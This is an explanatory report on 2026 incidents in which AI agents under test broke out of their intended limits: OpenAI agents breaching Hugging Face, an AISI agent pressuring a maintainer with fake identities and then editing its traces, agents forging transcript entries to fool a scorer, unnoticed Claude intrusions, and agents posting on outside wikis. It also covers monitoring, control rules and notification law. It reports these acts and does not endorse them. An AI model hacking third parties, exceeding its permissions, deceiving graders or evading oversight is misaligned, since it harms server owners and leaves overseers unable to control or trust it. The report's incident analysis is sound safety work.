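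On July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset and shared them with the other agents. The agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 on July 11, and by 16:07 an agent was running commands on one of those servers. In less than 13 hours, the agents went from running code on a single server to having administrator access to several of Hugging Face's computing clusters.

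No OpenAI alert flagged the intrusion while it was happening. The July 19 alert was for the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own network. Without that activity, OpenAI might have learned of its part in the intrusion only when Hugging Face's investigators contacted it.

### How two investigations turned out to be one

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion much sooner. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, says the company detected it "earlier this week". The company uses language models to sort through its security records, and it discovered the break-in from a combination of signals they picked out. By July 13 it had cut off the agents' access, about two days after they first obtained internal data from its servers.

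The disclosure attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system, but the system's model and operator were unknown at the time. Much of the traffic had come from a machine that an unrelated customer was renting from Modal, a cloud company, so the source address did not link the traffic to OpenAI or its agents.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Three days later, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another company's service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own incident response. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI realised its agents were responsible. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the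 agents' file-storage account in its own evidence.

The companies made the connection by comparing records that each had kept for its own reasons. They could have done so on July 17 if OpenAI had suspected its own agents and known which credentials to ask about.

### Rebuilding 17,600 actions

Hugging Face later published a technical timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The timeline covers about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13, or nearly three a minute on average. Most failed, according to Fortune (2026), so a log of only successful actions would have left out most of the campaign.

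The list of actions came mainly from the agents' own logs on the rented machine at Modal. Hugging Face recovered some of these logs while stopping the intrusion. It converted the entries into individual commands and matched them with its own server logs. This matching matters because the agents controlled the rented machine and could have altered what was on it.

The agents had encrypted many of the commands they sent. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the material with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked requests containing real attack code. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines, and deciphered most of the encrypted material. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days. An operator that plans to analyse its logs with AI should check beforehand that the model will process logs containing attack code.

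Hugging Face's records were less useful for explaining why the agents attacked. The company inferred that they wanted to steal the solutions to the test, but outside investigators with access to the agents' reasoning found that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, and already had a way to work out the answers.

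### Gaps and false entries in the transcripts

Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, carried out that investigation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

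Wijk and colleagues worked from about 1,300 transcripts, most of which lacked some of the agent's activity. One cause was that an agent's sandbox sometimes reset, which erased its recent history. Some transcripts also ended early. To estimate how much was missing, they took 100 random messages from the agents' message board and searched the transcripts for the action that had sent each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. They could check this only because the board was a separate record from the transcripts.

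The transcripts also had no times for individual actions. Wijk and colleagues had to estimate them, and checked their estimates against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. The omission is surprising in such detailed records of the agents' reasoning, since an ordinary firewall log records the time of every connection.

Agents created false entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, in which the recorded command was not the one that ran. The agents were preparing to deceive the automated scorer, and the false entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests. Wijk and colleagues can't rule out more skilful ones, which would be harder to find.

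OpenAI says none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. That is hard to reconcile with the 96 transcripts, unless they use a different log from the one OpenAI gave the investigators. The attempts are a real example of the problem that Dai and colleagues created deliberately in their experiments with false harness logs.

OpenAI set the investigation's dates and could remove non-public information from the report. To read the transcripts, the investigators depended heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and they found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They didn't examine how OpenAI had responded to its alerts, so the account of the four warnings relies on OpenAI's own statements.

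### A page a day earlier, and 30 minutes to decide

OpenAI already had software that reads models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running on these tests. OpenAI claims in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the software's current version would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

This is plausible, since the agents had regained internet access three days before the breach and discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. But the claim comes from a test run after OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour. The monitors may do worse on behaviour unlike that in the incident. A page also helps only if someone acts on it, and on June 27 nobody stopped the run.

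For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Previously, they could let the activity continue if they understood the alert and judged it harmless.

On July 19, the alert came at 12:03 UTC. At 14:43, the agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from one of OpenAI's stores. OpenAI began stopping the tests at 17:37. If the alert had paged someone at once and counted as severe, the rule would have required a pause by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets.

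Much depends on which alerts count as severe. A network scan like the one on June 27 might not qualify, because security teams see many harmless scans. The agents would also have carried out about 80 more actions in thirty minutes at the average pace of the Hugging Face campaign. OpenAI is working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers a page.

The company has also changed how it isolates its research systems:

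- It removed the package service from the environment where the tests ran.
- High-risk work may no longer have any route to the internet, direct or indirect, except a service that supplies stored copies of web pages for specific needs.
- Two separate layers of network controls now apply to high-risk work, so that one flaw shouldn't be enough to get out.
- Monitoring of models' reasoning is compulsory in all tests and reinforcement learning that involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

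OpenAI shut down the research model that had driven most of the attack and temporarily paused reinforcement learning on the models it planned to release. These are substantial changes, but so far the evidence for how well they work comes mainly from OpenAI's own descriptions.

### Open internet access at AISI

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which agents had to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, and had arranged for the model makers' safety filters to be off. The agents didn't have to escape to reach the live internet, because AISI had given them access so that they could download tools.

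In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that AISI had not approved. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in 1 of its 35 runs. There were none in the 44 runs with other models. Most of the 19 actions were part of one long effort by a single agent.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project on GitHub. It created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. After someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Anyone who relied on the GitHub page alone could therefore have been misled.

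The activity began on July 25. On the morning of July 28, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's transcript within minutes, and AISI stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

The response was fast, but the detection was partly luck. AISI's general system monitoring wasn't designed to follow the test. An unusual kind of traffic triggered it, but ordinary visits to GitHub, which the test allowed, might never have done so. AISI admits that monitoring built for the test could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

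AISI also gives two reasons why the agents may have gone so far. Nobody had told them to limit their use of the internet or to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the intended limits. Neither reason fully explains the behavior, because some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed.

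AISI is now adding to these simulated networks the detailed network controls it already had in its other evaluations. Staff must justify internet access for each test, and AISI will add monitoring of the agents as they work. AISI had accepted the risk of open access with earlier, weaker models and says it didn't reconsider soon enough.

### Anthropic's unnoticed connections

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic looked for similar cases in 141,006 of its own test runs in which its model Claude could have obtained internet access. It found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to an organisation's live systems. The incidents involved six runs, four of which affected the same organisation, and the earliest took place in April, according to Willison (2026).

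All three incidents happened in tests with Irregular, a company that evaluates models for Anthropic. The models had to find a hidden piece of data in a practice environment that was supposed to be closed. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the environment connected to the internet. Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation with no internet access, so it could easily have mistaken a real company's server for part of the exercise.

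GovTech's *Anthropic Discloses Three Unauthorized AI Cyber Intrusions* reports that neither Anthropic nor the three organisations noticed the intrusions at the time. The transcripts had been available since April, but Anthropic didn't search them for intrusions until another company had a public incident. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a wider search of 481 million transcripts later brought the number of cases to four, all in tests built by the same partner.

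Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new automated check for attempts to break out of a test and for unexpected internet access. The check blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This is stricter than OpenAI's 30-minute rule, because the agent can't continue while someone decides. Anthropic also reviewed recent tests that ran inside its own sandbox software and found no case of a model breaking out to reach anything outside it, but found several configuration mistakes that models had used.

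In October, Anthropic disclosed milder cases in which Claude had used live websites in ways nobody intended. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages when it submitted a false tip on a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but didn't mention submitting forms.

On September 28, Anthropic found a tip that Claude had sent to a police department 72 days earlier, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The department's system had marked the tip as spam, so no investigator acted on it. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

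### Failed, misconfigured and overly broad limits

| Case | Access permitted | What went wrong | How the operator found out | Delay | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Software packages, through one internal service | The boundary failed | A security alert, then contact with Hugging Face | 8 days from the first exposure of Hugging Face's data to the alert, 9 to the link | Separate layers of isolation; the 30-minute rule |
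| AISI, July | Open internet | The permission was too broad | General traffic monitoring | Up to 3 days | Detailed network controls; monitoring during tests |
| Anthropic and Irregular, from April | None intended | The boundary was misconfigured | A review of stored runs | Roughly three months for the earliest | A check that blocks the action and ends the task |
| Anthropic, police tip | Live websites | The permission was too broad | Anthropic found it afterwards | 72 days | No live internet in internal evaluations |

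These failures need different remedies. OpenAI's boundary stopped direct connections, but its agents got past it by exploiting flaws that nobody knew about. More careful configuration wouldn't have prevented that, though a second, independent boundary might have.

The outside connection in Anthropic's tests would have been much easier to catch. Before each run, a short script could have tried to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox and blocked the test if it connected. Anthropic and Irregular would also have had to agree in writing on which of them was responsible for running the script.

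AISI's network worked as its staff had configured it, so neither an extra boundary nor a connection test would have helped. AISI's mistake was to give agents access to the whole internet when they needed only some tools. The police tip was a similar case, but even a list of permitted sites might not have stopped it, because Claude was supposed to visit the page. The operator needed a rule against submitting forms, like the read-only rule in the charting package's policy.

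### Why the cases don't give a rate

None of these cases shows how often agents misuse outside access in ordinary work. The tests at OpenAI and AISI involved hacking tasks, with safety filters off. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. An office agent with an impossible task can usually stop and ask someone. OpenAI also found that giving the models ChatGPT's instructions and harness could reduce their tendency to compromise outside systems more than a hundredfold.

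The counts also vary too much to give a general rate. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%), while Anthropic's first review found six serious runs in 141,006 (about 0.004%). This almost two-thousandfold difference mostly reflects what the agents were doing, whether they could reach the internet, and what each organisation chose to count.

The count is also biased downward, because it includes only incidents that someone has found. Anthropic's came to light only because of OpenAI's, and the operators of most agents have never done a search as large as the one that covered 141,006 runs. Ordinary agents also often have working credentials for real systems, which the test agents had to look for. The cases show that serious unauthorised access can happen and go unnoticed for months, but an operator who wants to know how common it is will have to search its own logs.

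### What the cases mean for the five views

OpenAI's default-deny network controls partly worked. They blocked at least one direct attempt to reach the internet on July 9, before the agent found another way out. The weak point was the package service, which had much wider access than the agents it served. If the freight company ran its own package server, it would need to restrict where both the server and the agent could connect.

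Hugging Face's systems accepted the 14 exposed tokens because they were valid, although their owners had never given them to an agent. Tokens that work only with a matching key would have been useless to anyone who found them without the key. But the agents also obtained administrator credentials that OpenAI's package service accepted as genuine, so verifiable grants of access offer little protection once an attacker controls the system that issues them. OpenAI had also given many agents the same credential for that service, which made the agents harder to tell apart in its logs.

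One of the agents recognised that Hugging Face was outside its task and paused. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as authorisation and carried on, although neither had the authority to approve this. A harness that required a grant from an outside authorisation server wouldn't have accepted the message.

OpenAI later ran its automated reviewer on several of the transcripts and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. That is encouraging, although OpenAI ran this test after the fact and on its own incident. Human review had mixed results. A volunteer maintainer stopped the malicious code in AISI's case, while professional responders at OpenAI looked at a real problem and let it continue. The maintainer had a clear decision to make about whether to accept the code, but the responders had no rule for when to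 stop a strange but apparently contained test. OpenAI's new rule is meant to fill that gap.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion days before OpenAI knew of it, which supports giving server owners a central role. But Hugging Face is a technology company with its own AI-assisted monitoring. The three organisations in Anthropic's first review noticed nothing, and a customs broker with one administrator probably wouldn't either. So an operator can't assume its agent behaved properly just because a server's owner reported nothing.

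**Records the agent doesn't write**

OpenAI identified its own agents through evidence that Hugging Face held. The outside investigators could estimate the gaps in the transcripts because they could compare the transcripts with the message board. Both cases support keeping more than one record.

Anthropic could find the incident from April only because it still had the transcripts in late July.

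## When affected server owners were told, and who must be told

Server owners can't read an operator's transcripts, so they often depend on the operator to explain what an agent did. In 2026, researchers and journalists used traces on public websites to report several cases before OpenAI did. These traces may show what contacted a server but rarely prove who was running it.

### What outsiders found

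DseWiki is a 25-year-old German-language wiki for programmers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. In May and June, AI agents turned it into a message board. Sydney Von Arx, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd discovered the pages in late August while looking for unauthorised agent activity. They told Reuters they had found more than 15,000 edits.

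The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* reports that some agents used names such as "OpenAIResearcher", but anyone could have chosen those names. About 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI shares with many other customers. TechSpot also mentions visits from addresses that OpenAI owns, which were better evidence that the agents were OpenAI's. OpenAI later confirmed that they were.

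The known harm was modest. A moderator had to delete pages, and Satter and Seetharaman of Reuters describe this kind of behaviour as short of hacking and in some ways closer to spam. But OpenAI had prohibited the agents from posting anything, according to *OpenAI's rogue AI agents accessed more websites to communicate than originally believed* in Tom's Hardware, and they posted on many other sites too. Investigators have identified 18 to 23 sites that may be affected, including a chemistry wiki that a high-school teacher created in 2008. They linked the sites through identical strings of data, similar usernames and the same obscure research questions, such as one about cancer prevalence in Iowa.

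An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the German activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face intrusion and wouldn't have belonged in a report on that intrusion. That doesn't explain why OpenAI didn't report the German activity separately.

Transluce, a lab that studies AI behaviour, found traces of agent activity on urlquery.net, a security service that opens web addresses submitted by users and publishes many of the results. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) collected about 30,000 scans that may have come from agents between November 2025 and September 2026. They are more confident that the activity from March 6 onwards came from agents. The agents were mostly trying to get public data, such as Thai drug-enforcement statistics, and used the service to get around limits on their access.

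In May and June, agents also tried to break into three sites: the University of New Mexico's digital library, the public data site Data USA, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Cable and colleagues link the last two attempts to the DseWiki agents because the targets, methods and timing match. They found no sign that any of the three attempts succeeded, but they couldn't see private scans. The agents were doing ordinary research, so behavior like the July intrusion isn't limited to hacking tests.

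A follow-up report, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), describes failed attempts against a US Department of Education site and Canada's national archives, and identifies no access to non-public information. However, use of urlquery doesn't by itself show that an agent is OpenAI's. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* page lists a series of newspaper searches made through urlquery by an unknown model and operator.

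Rowan Howard-Jones, an independent researcher, used Transluce's data to study UNCTADstat, the statistics site of the UN's trade and development agency, UNCTAD. Agents sent the site more than 16,000 requests between April 13 and June 19. Some requests contained labels such as CHATGPTTEST1, and the activity was also connected to a wiki associated with OpenAI's agents. The report calls OpenAI "highly likely" to be the operator, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI agents allegedly scanned a UN data hub over 16,000 times*. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and offered to brief the UN. This response suggests OpenAI was involved but doesn't confirm that its agents sent every request.

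The requests averaged about 235 a day, which is probably a light load for a public statistics site unless they came in bursts. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI AI agents bombarded UN website with 16,000 queries* reports no confirmed data theft or breach of UN systems.

The digital forensics company Asymmetric Security reported the widest set of targets. It found that agents had taken data from 55 websites between March and September 20, including those of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Mayo Clinic. Most of the data was public, according to Smalley's (2026) *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*. The agents also removed some records or made them private, which limited what outsiders could check. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government websites* reports that Asymmetric couldn't establish whether the agents meant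 to hide their activity.

Asymmetric names OpenAI as the operator. OpenAI replied that it was reviewing its models' misaligned activity, meaning behaviour its developers didn't intend, and that most of what it had detected involved "routine research tasks". This reply supports a link to OpenAI but doesn't confirm it for each of the 55 sites. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which was on the list, said nobody had accessed private information. The CDC and the Mayo Clinic didn't comment. One of Asymmetric's founders said OpenAI holds most of the records of its agents' reasoning and the affected sites hold some records of their own, according to Antena 3's *Au acționat ca niște hackeri umani*, a Romanian summary of Financial Times reporting.

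### Eighty-four days in Australia

In June, an OpenAI model researching public spending on medicines reached non-public files on Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. Medicare is the national health insurance system.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 18 | The model accessed the files |
| Mid-August | OpenAI found the activity while reviewing past runs |
| September 10 | OpenAI emailed a publicly listed government address |
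| September 15 | The message reached the government's cyber security department |
| September 23 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breaches |
| September 28 | OpenAI published an apology |
| October 6 | Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary inquiry |

The government waited 84 days for the first email. For roughly the first two months, OpenAI didn't know what its model had done, and after finding out, it took nearly four weeks to write. The email went to a general inbox that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*, and took another five days to reach the right department. With better monitoring, OpenAI would have found out sooner, and a firm deadline would have made it write sooner. It could have avoided the final five-day delay just by finding the right person to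 contact.

The acting prime minister, Richard Marles, said the agent had accessed public and non-public files. According to Mint, officials said that the portal held statistics and no individual medical information, and that the underlying Medicare systems were not compromised.

Accounts differ on how much of the access was unauthorised. OpenAI admits unauthorised access to Australian government "websites" in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and names four public bodies. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports confirmed unauthorised access only to the Medicare portal and says the other interactions involved public information. Both accounts could be right if "unauthorised" covers obtaining public information in a way the site's owner didn't permit.

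Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the delay. At the inquiry, Kwon accepted that it is "better to inform, even with partial information", and said OpenAI now notifies affected parties immediately, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website* reports that OpenAI also promised a task force with independent Australian experts to focus on notification and coordination with the government. The government has launched its own task force and is considering further regulation.

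### OpenAI's review and its notices

To find other cases, OpenAI is searching about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of training and testing records, month by month. Zahn reports in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* that the search uses about 7,000 specialised processors and costs more than $500,000 a day. AI models narrow the results in three passes, and then people investigate each remaining case.

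On September 25, OpenAI said it had notified dozens of outside parties. It later said it had notified more than 100 as of September 26. After a month of searching, it had found nothing else on the scale of the Hugging Face intrusion, but it expected to send more notices.

OpenAI notifies an organisation if a model bypassed the organisation's security controls without permission or affected the availability of its services. According to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*, it also does so if misaligned behaviour harmed a site in other ways, such as by posting messages that somebody had to clean up. If OpenAI can't tell whether information was meant to be public, it tends to send a notice anyway.

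A notice therefore means that OpenAI has found activity that met these criteria. It doesn't establish that anyone accessed private information or compromised a system. Owners who haven't received a notice can't yet rule out such activity, because the search is continuing. The figure of 100 is the number of organisations notified, not confirmed breaches. OpenAI generally withholds their names, but recipients can disclose their notices.

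To be useful, a notice has to help the owner find the activity in its own logs. After its agent's unplanned login to the shipping line's server, the freight company could write:

> Our reporting agent was logged in to your server on November 12 from 02:14 to 02:17 UTC, using the account `freight-booking`. The connection came from 203.0.113.24. You had not agreed to this use. According to our log, the agent read one file, `sailings.csv`, and changed nothing, but we can't confirm that from our side. We have blocked the agent's access and kept our logs. Please replace the account's password and check your own records. Our IT manager is available at this number at any hour.

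The shipping line can use the time, address and account to check the company's report within minutes. The message also separates what the company knows from what only the shipping line can verify.

### The September reporting framework

OpenAI's public reports are separate from these notices. Its *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on September 16, describes the reporting process and presents six initial reports. Any employee can flag a case, and safety staff decide what to publish. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, each report will cover what happened, any harm, and how OpenAI discovered it.

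The framework has three tracks, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*:

| Track | Target for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Six business days |
| Minor investigation | Twelve business days |
| Larger investigation | No fixed timetable |

*OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the Hugging Face case would have gone into the third track, which covers complex cases, particularly those involving outsiders. The cases that matter most to server owners may therefore have no publication deadline. A complex investigation can reasonably take longer, but OpenAI could still set a deadline for a short first statement. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) points out that the framework is also voluntary, so OpenAI can keep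 some incidents private.

OpenAI says the six reports describe individual cases and don't show how often such behaviour occurs. It also says the industry has no shared standard for these disclosures. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that OpenAI is working on proposals for reporting safety and security incidents to the US government.

### What present law requires

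The main European and US state rules require reports to authorities, or to people whose data was exposed. None of the rules below gives every server owner a right to be told when an agent has improperly accessed their server.

| Law | Who must report | To whom | What triggers the duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 33 and 34 | The organisation responsible for personal data | The data-protection authority; also the people affected if the risk to them is high | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours for the authority; "without undue delay" for people |
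| EU AI Act, Article 73 | The provider of a high-risk AI system | The national market surveillance authority | A "serious incident" | 15 days at most, less for the gravest cases |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | The provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | A "serious incident" | Without undue delay |
| California's SB 53 | The developer of a frontier model | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours to an appropriate authority if death or serious injury is imminent |
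| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | A large developer of frontier models | State authorities | A safety incident tied to severe harm | 72 hours |

Under the GDPR, the 72 hours start when the responsible organisation becomes aware of the breach. If the freight company's agent opens a file of customers' names on the broker's machine, the broker may have to report the breach but not know about it. A processor, a company that handles personal data on another's behalf, must tell that other company about a breach, but the law has no equivalent rule for an outsider whose agent got in. If the agent copied the names, the freight company could also have data-protection duties.

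Agents sometimes put their operator's own data at risk. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had sent training and evaluation data to outside services, and that OpenAI removed user images from hosting sites. If a person can be identified in such an image, posting it could be a personal-data breach at OpenAI, even if the hosting site suffered no intrusion.

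The AI Act counts an incident as serious only if it involves death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The Act applies mainly to models and systems that companies place on the EU market or put into service there, so it may not cover models that a company uses only internally. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, reports that Europe's rules may not cover the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion.

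California's definition is similarly demanding. It includes deaths or injuries from a loss of control over a model, and harm from a "catastrophic" risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It also includes a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises such a risk, unless this happens in a test designed to elicit deception. An agent reading an unpublished statistics file would not meet this definition.

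The Medicare case therefore seems not to be covered by any of these rules. The agent's access was improper, but the portal held no individual medical records and nobody has reported serious damage. Australia's own data-breach scheme also applies only when personal information is involved and serious harm is likely. The rules seem not to cover the messages on DseWiki or the requests to UNCTADstat either, nor the freight company's login to the shipping line if `sailings.csv` contains only ships and dates. The state laws wouldn't apply to the freight company whatever the file contained, because it doesn't develop frontier models.

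A contract could fill the gap between companies that already work together. The freight company and the broker could agree to tell each other within a day about any improper access. But an agent may contact servers whose owners have never heard of the operator, and those owners are the least likely to work out whom to ask.

After OpenAI notified UNCTAD, the agency called for mandatory reporting, according to Arete News' *OpenAI ‘rogue AI’ incident tests safeguards debated at U.N* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member, asked whether the DseWiki case proved the need for mandatory rules. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI would support such rules.

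### Every improper contact, or only the serious ones

Server owners need prompt notice because they hold some of the evidence, and it expires. If the shipping line keeps login records for 30 days, a notice after 84 days arrives too late for anyone to check the agent's account of what it read. Prompt notice also matters because only the owner can replace the password, decide whether a file was meant to be public, or see that several operators' agents have used the same weakness.

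An operator may also misjudge how serious an incident is. The freight company might think a list of ships and dates is harmless, not knowing that the shipping line treats unpublished sailings as confidential. OpenAI already recognises this kind of uncertainty by sending notices when it doesn't know whether data was public.

The first argument for thresholds is that server owners could get too many notices. In the earlier example of 10,000 new contacts a day, the automated reviewer let one improper contact through each day, which the operator could easily report. But if a thousand such operators each sent one notice a day, and one in fifty concerned the same popular site, its owner would get 20 a day. Most might describe a few unnecessary page requests, and staff could miss the one about a stolen password.

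A volunteer who runs an old wiki could find even a single notice alarming and not know what to do with it. Notices can also reveal weaknesses that the owner hasn't fixed, so operators need to send them privately and to the right person.

Under either approach, if the duty to notify begins when an operator discovers an improper contact, an operator that never checks its logs never has anything to report. OpenAI has attracted criticism partly because it looked for such contacts. A notification rule would work much better if operators also had to review their logs at set intervals, or if the deadline started when their monitoring first raised an alert.

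Separate notification rules for regulators and owners would resolve much of the disagreement. Regulators don't need a report on each unwanted visit to a statistics site, so high thresholds make sense for them. Owners need to be told sooner and about smaller incidents. A workable rule would give an operator three days to notify the owner when an agent used a credential without permission, reached non-public material, changed something or disrupted a service. A monthly summary could cover excessive requests to public pages, so UNCTADstat's owner would have received about three notices for the 16,000 requests to the site.

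The operator does not need to notify a server's owner about contacts it blocked before they reached the server. The charting package's script never reached the statistics server, so the server's owner has nothing to investigate.

OpenAI's criteria are already fairly close to this rule, and the company is handling the most serious cases before lower-risk ones such as excessive queries. But it has lacked a deadline that an owner could hold it to. Kwon's promise of immediate notice is an improvement, but the Medicare case shows why the deadline should also require the operator to reach someone who can act.

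### Shortening the search with a register

OpenAI has to search 50 petabytes largely because it is looking for improper contacts among records of everything its agents did. A record of only the contacts would be far smaller. At 512 bytes each, the size of an entry in Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder, a billion contacts would fill 512 gigabytes, about a hundred-thousandth of the 50 petabytes.

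A program could compare those contacts with the register and flag every server with no entry, every login where the register permits only reading, and every contact made after an entry closed. Investigators would then open the full transcripts only for the flagged contacts. The freight company found the November 12 login this way.

The method would have worked less well for the Medicare statistics, because a visit to the portal would match a register entry that covers all public pages. To catch improper requests, the gateway would need to record more than the server's name, such as whether the site refused earlier requests or whether the agent reached a section not normally open to the public. Even then, some improper requests will look ordinary, so the operator would still have to search samples of full transcripts.

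If an agent's contact with a server was unplanned, the register won't list the owner's contact details. Websites can publish a security contact in a standard file, security.txt, and an operator could save that address when its agent first visits. If there is no file, the operator should telephone the owner or ask the country's cyber security agency to pass on the message, and record when a person confirms receiving it.
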